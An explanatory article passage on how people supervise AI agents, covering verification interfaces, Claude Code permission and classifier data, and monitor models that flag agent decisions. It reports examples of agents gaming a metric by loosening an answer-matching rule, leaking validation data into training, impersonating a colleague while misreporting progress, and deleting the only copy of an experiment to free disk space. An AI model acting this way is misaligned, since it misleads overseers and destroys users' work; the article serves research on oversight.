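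Removing the process caused other problems. Participants who saw the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. One said the specification's context was "very torn apart". Knowing the process also helped some people find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, although the task required it to.

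Supporting evidence could mislead people too. One participant accepted a wrong result because the summary showed evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". Participants praised the specification's list of assumptions, which showed them choices they might not have thought of themselves.

### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the agent had contradicted it and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown.

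Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one. The results came from real runs of Magentic-UI with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and half of them were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare seconds with points on a rating scale. Theirs is Hedges' g, which is roughly:

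g = (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / standard deviation

People who correctly spotted an error took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one, a difference of −41 seconds. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, is about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whether it is positive or negative.

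| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to spot an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect of −0.65 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved any time. Across all judgments, right and wrong, the saving was only 12 seconds. The interval for the rise in confidence starts at about zero. Both intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people.

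The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct results, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people accepted 22 of the 24 correct results (92%) with the old interface and all 24 with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results (54%) with each.

The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand, but they ticked every requirement that was described as met in the agent's trace, even if the agent had not met it. An automatic version that relied on the trace would make the same mistakes. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere. One said they had to trust the agent to search thoroughly, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

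The study is harder to interpret because participants could use the web freely. Many participants repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

### How people supervise a coding agent at work

Data from everyday use show how much supervision people choose when nobody has asked them to look for errors. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%.

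Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. The two trends are compatible, because someone who reviews each action before it runs can reject a bad one then and rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

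The data fit that interpretation but do not establish it. Users who find the agent unreliable may give up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. Users also interrupt for different reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when users changed what they wanted. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

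Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found less human involvement in more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suspects that complex tasks also come more often from experienced users.

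Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What an approval rate leaves out

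Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not evidence that a user is careless. Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. A user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all 10 dangerous ones.

The same problem affects the figures for automatic approval, interruptions and rejected plans. A log records what a user clicked, but not whether the action was right. A user may reject a plan because it is faulty or because they have changed their mind.

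Anthropic avoided this problem by planting known mistakes. Through a research vendor, it recruited 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

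An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. It checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and independent researchers have yet to repeat the test. The testers worked in an environment built for the test, so mistakes mattered less to them than to developers working on their own projects. The announcement also does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

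Even a perfect version of this classifier would leave much of the checking to the user, because it would not block actions that are neither destructive nor irreversible, such as guessing the price of an aquarium ticket.

### Showing only the decisions that matter

One response is to leave out the routine steps and point users to the few choices that could change the result. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* by using a second language model as a monitor. It reads the agent's work and reports these choices to the user, with the evidence for them.

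Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test how often a model's answers exactly match the expected ones. The agent changes the rule to accept answers with a similar meaning. "The French capital" now counts as correct where the expected answer is "Paris", so the score rises even though the model hasn't improved. The code still runs and may pass all its tests.

The evidence for such a change may be scattered across a long record. Before the monitor reads the record, a program groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response, then sorts these groups by task. For code, it groups each operation with the conditions under which it runs and its result. Every item keeps a link to its source. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so only the monitor judges what matters.

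Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors, with and without this preparation, on three sets of 100 examples:

- In the first, the researchers had deleted requirements from a software project's description, and the monitor had to find choices in the code that the description no longer covered.
- In the second, they had changed the code so that it no longer matched its description but still passed the existing tests.
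- The third used real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision behind it.

In the real sessions, a monitor scored a hit if it cited at least one of the passages reviewers marked as essential evidence. The preparation raised the hit rate of all eight models, from an average of 50.5% to 56.4%. The best models reached 61%. Long records remained difficult, with three of the models averaging 42% in the longest third of sessions without the preparation and 53% with it. In the second set, all eight models also became better at pointing to the changed lines of code.

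For one model, the hit rate in the real sessions rose while its descriptions of the decisions became slightly less accurate, so finding the evidence did not guarantee understanding the decision. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, and too many of them would bring back the fatigue the monitor is supposed to prevent. The real sessions contain only decisions that a user eventually noticed, and those that nobody noticed may be harder for a monitor to catch too.

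The researchers did not measure whether the monitor helps users, but they added it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. In each case, Codex disclosed the key issue only with the monitor. In one, the plan included two measures of success but didn't specify which had priority, so the agent asked and the user chose. In another, the agent had added validation data, which should be kept for testing, to a model's training data, and the score had apparently improved as a result. These five chosen cases illustrate how the monitor could work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

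### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Another response is to have a model point to the faulty step. This could save a reviewer reading, because the first mistake may come long before anything looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer would have to look further back than those 81 turns to find out why the agent was stuck.

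Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Checking only the final outcome can miss damage an agent did along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built successfully, and the run counted as solved.

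Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a thought or action that is wrong on the evidence it had at the time, and that leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators marked each run separately and agreed well, and a third settled disagreements. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never detected the error.

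The researchers then asked six leading language models to find the first mistake. The best score was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Runs in these two fields average about 30 steps, so picking a step at random would succeed roughly 3% of the time. The models did worse on longer runs, where a reviewer would need the most help. Newer models were already available when the paper appeared, so the best score may now be higher.

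Scout, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the marked runs, located mistakes better than all six models, including on scientific tasks, which were not part of its training. The researchers then had agents attempt each task several times and used Scout to choose the best attempt. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer-use tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% in software engineering and from 50.1% to 53.2% in biological data analysis.

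In those tests a program acted on Scout's scores, so the gains do not show how well a person would use the scores. A person who trusts a wrong flag might do worse than one who gets no flag. Suppose a model flags one step in each of 100 failed runs and is right 32 times. In the other 68, the reviewer opens a step that is not where the run first went wrong. If that step looks correct, they may accept the result more confidently than before, as people did with the green ticks. A test with users would need to include wrong flags and runs without errors, and compare people who see the flags with people who get only the trace.
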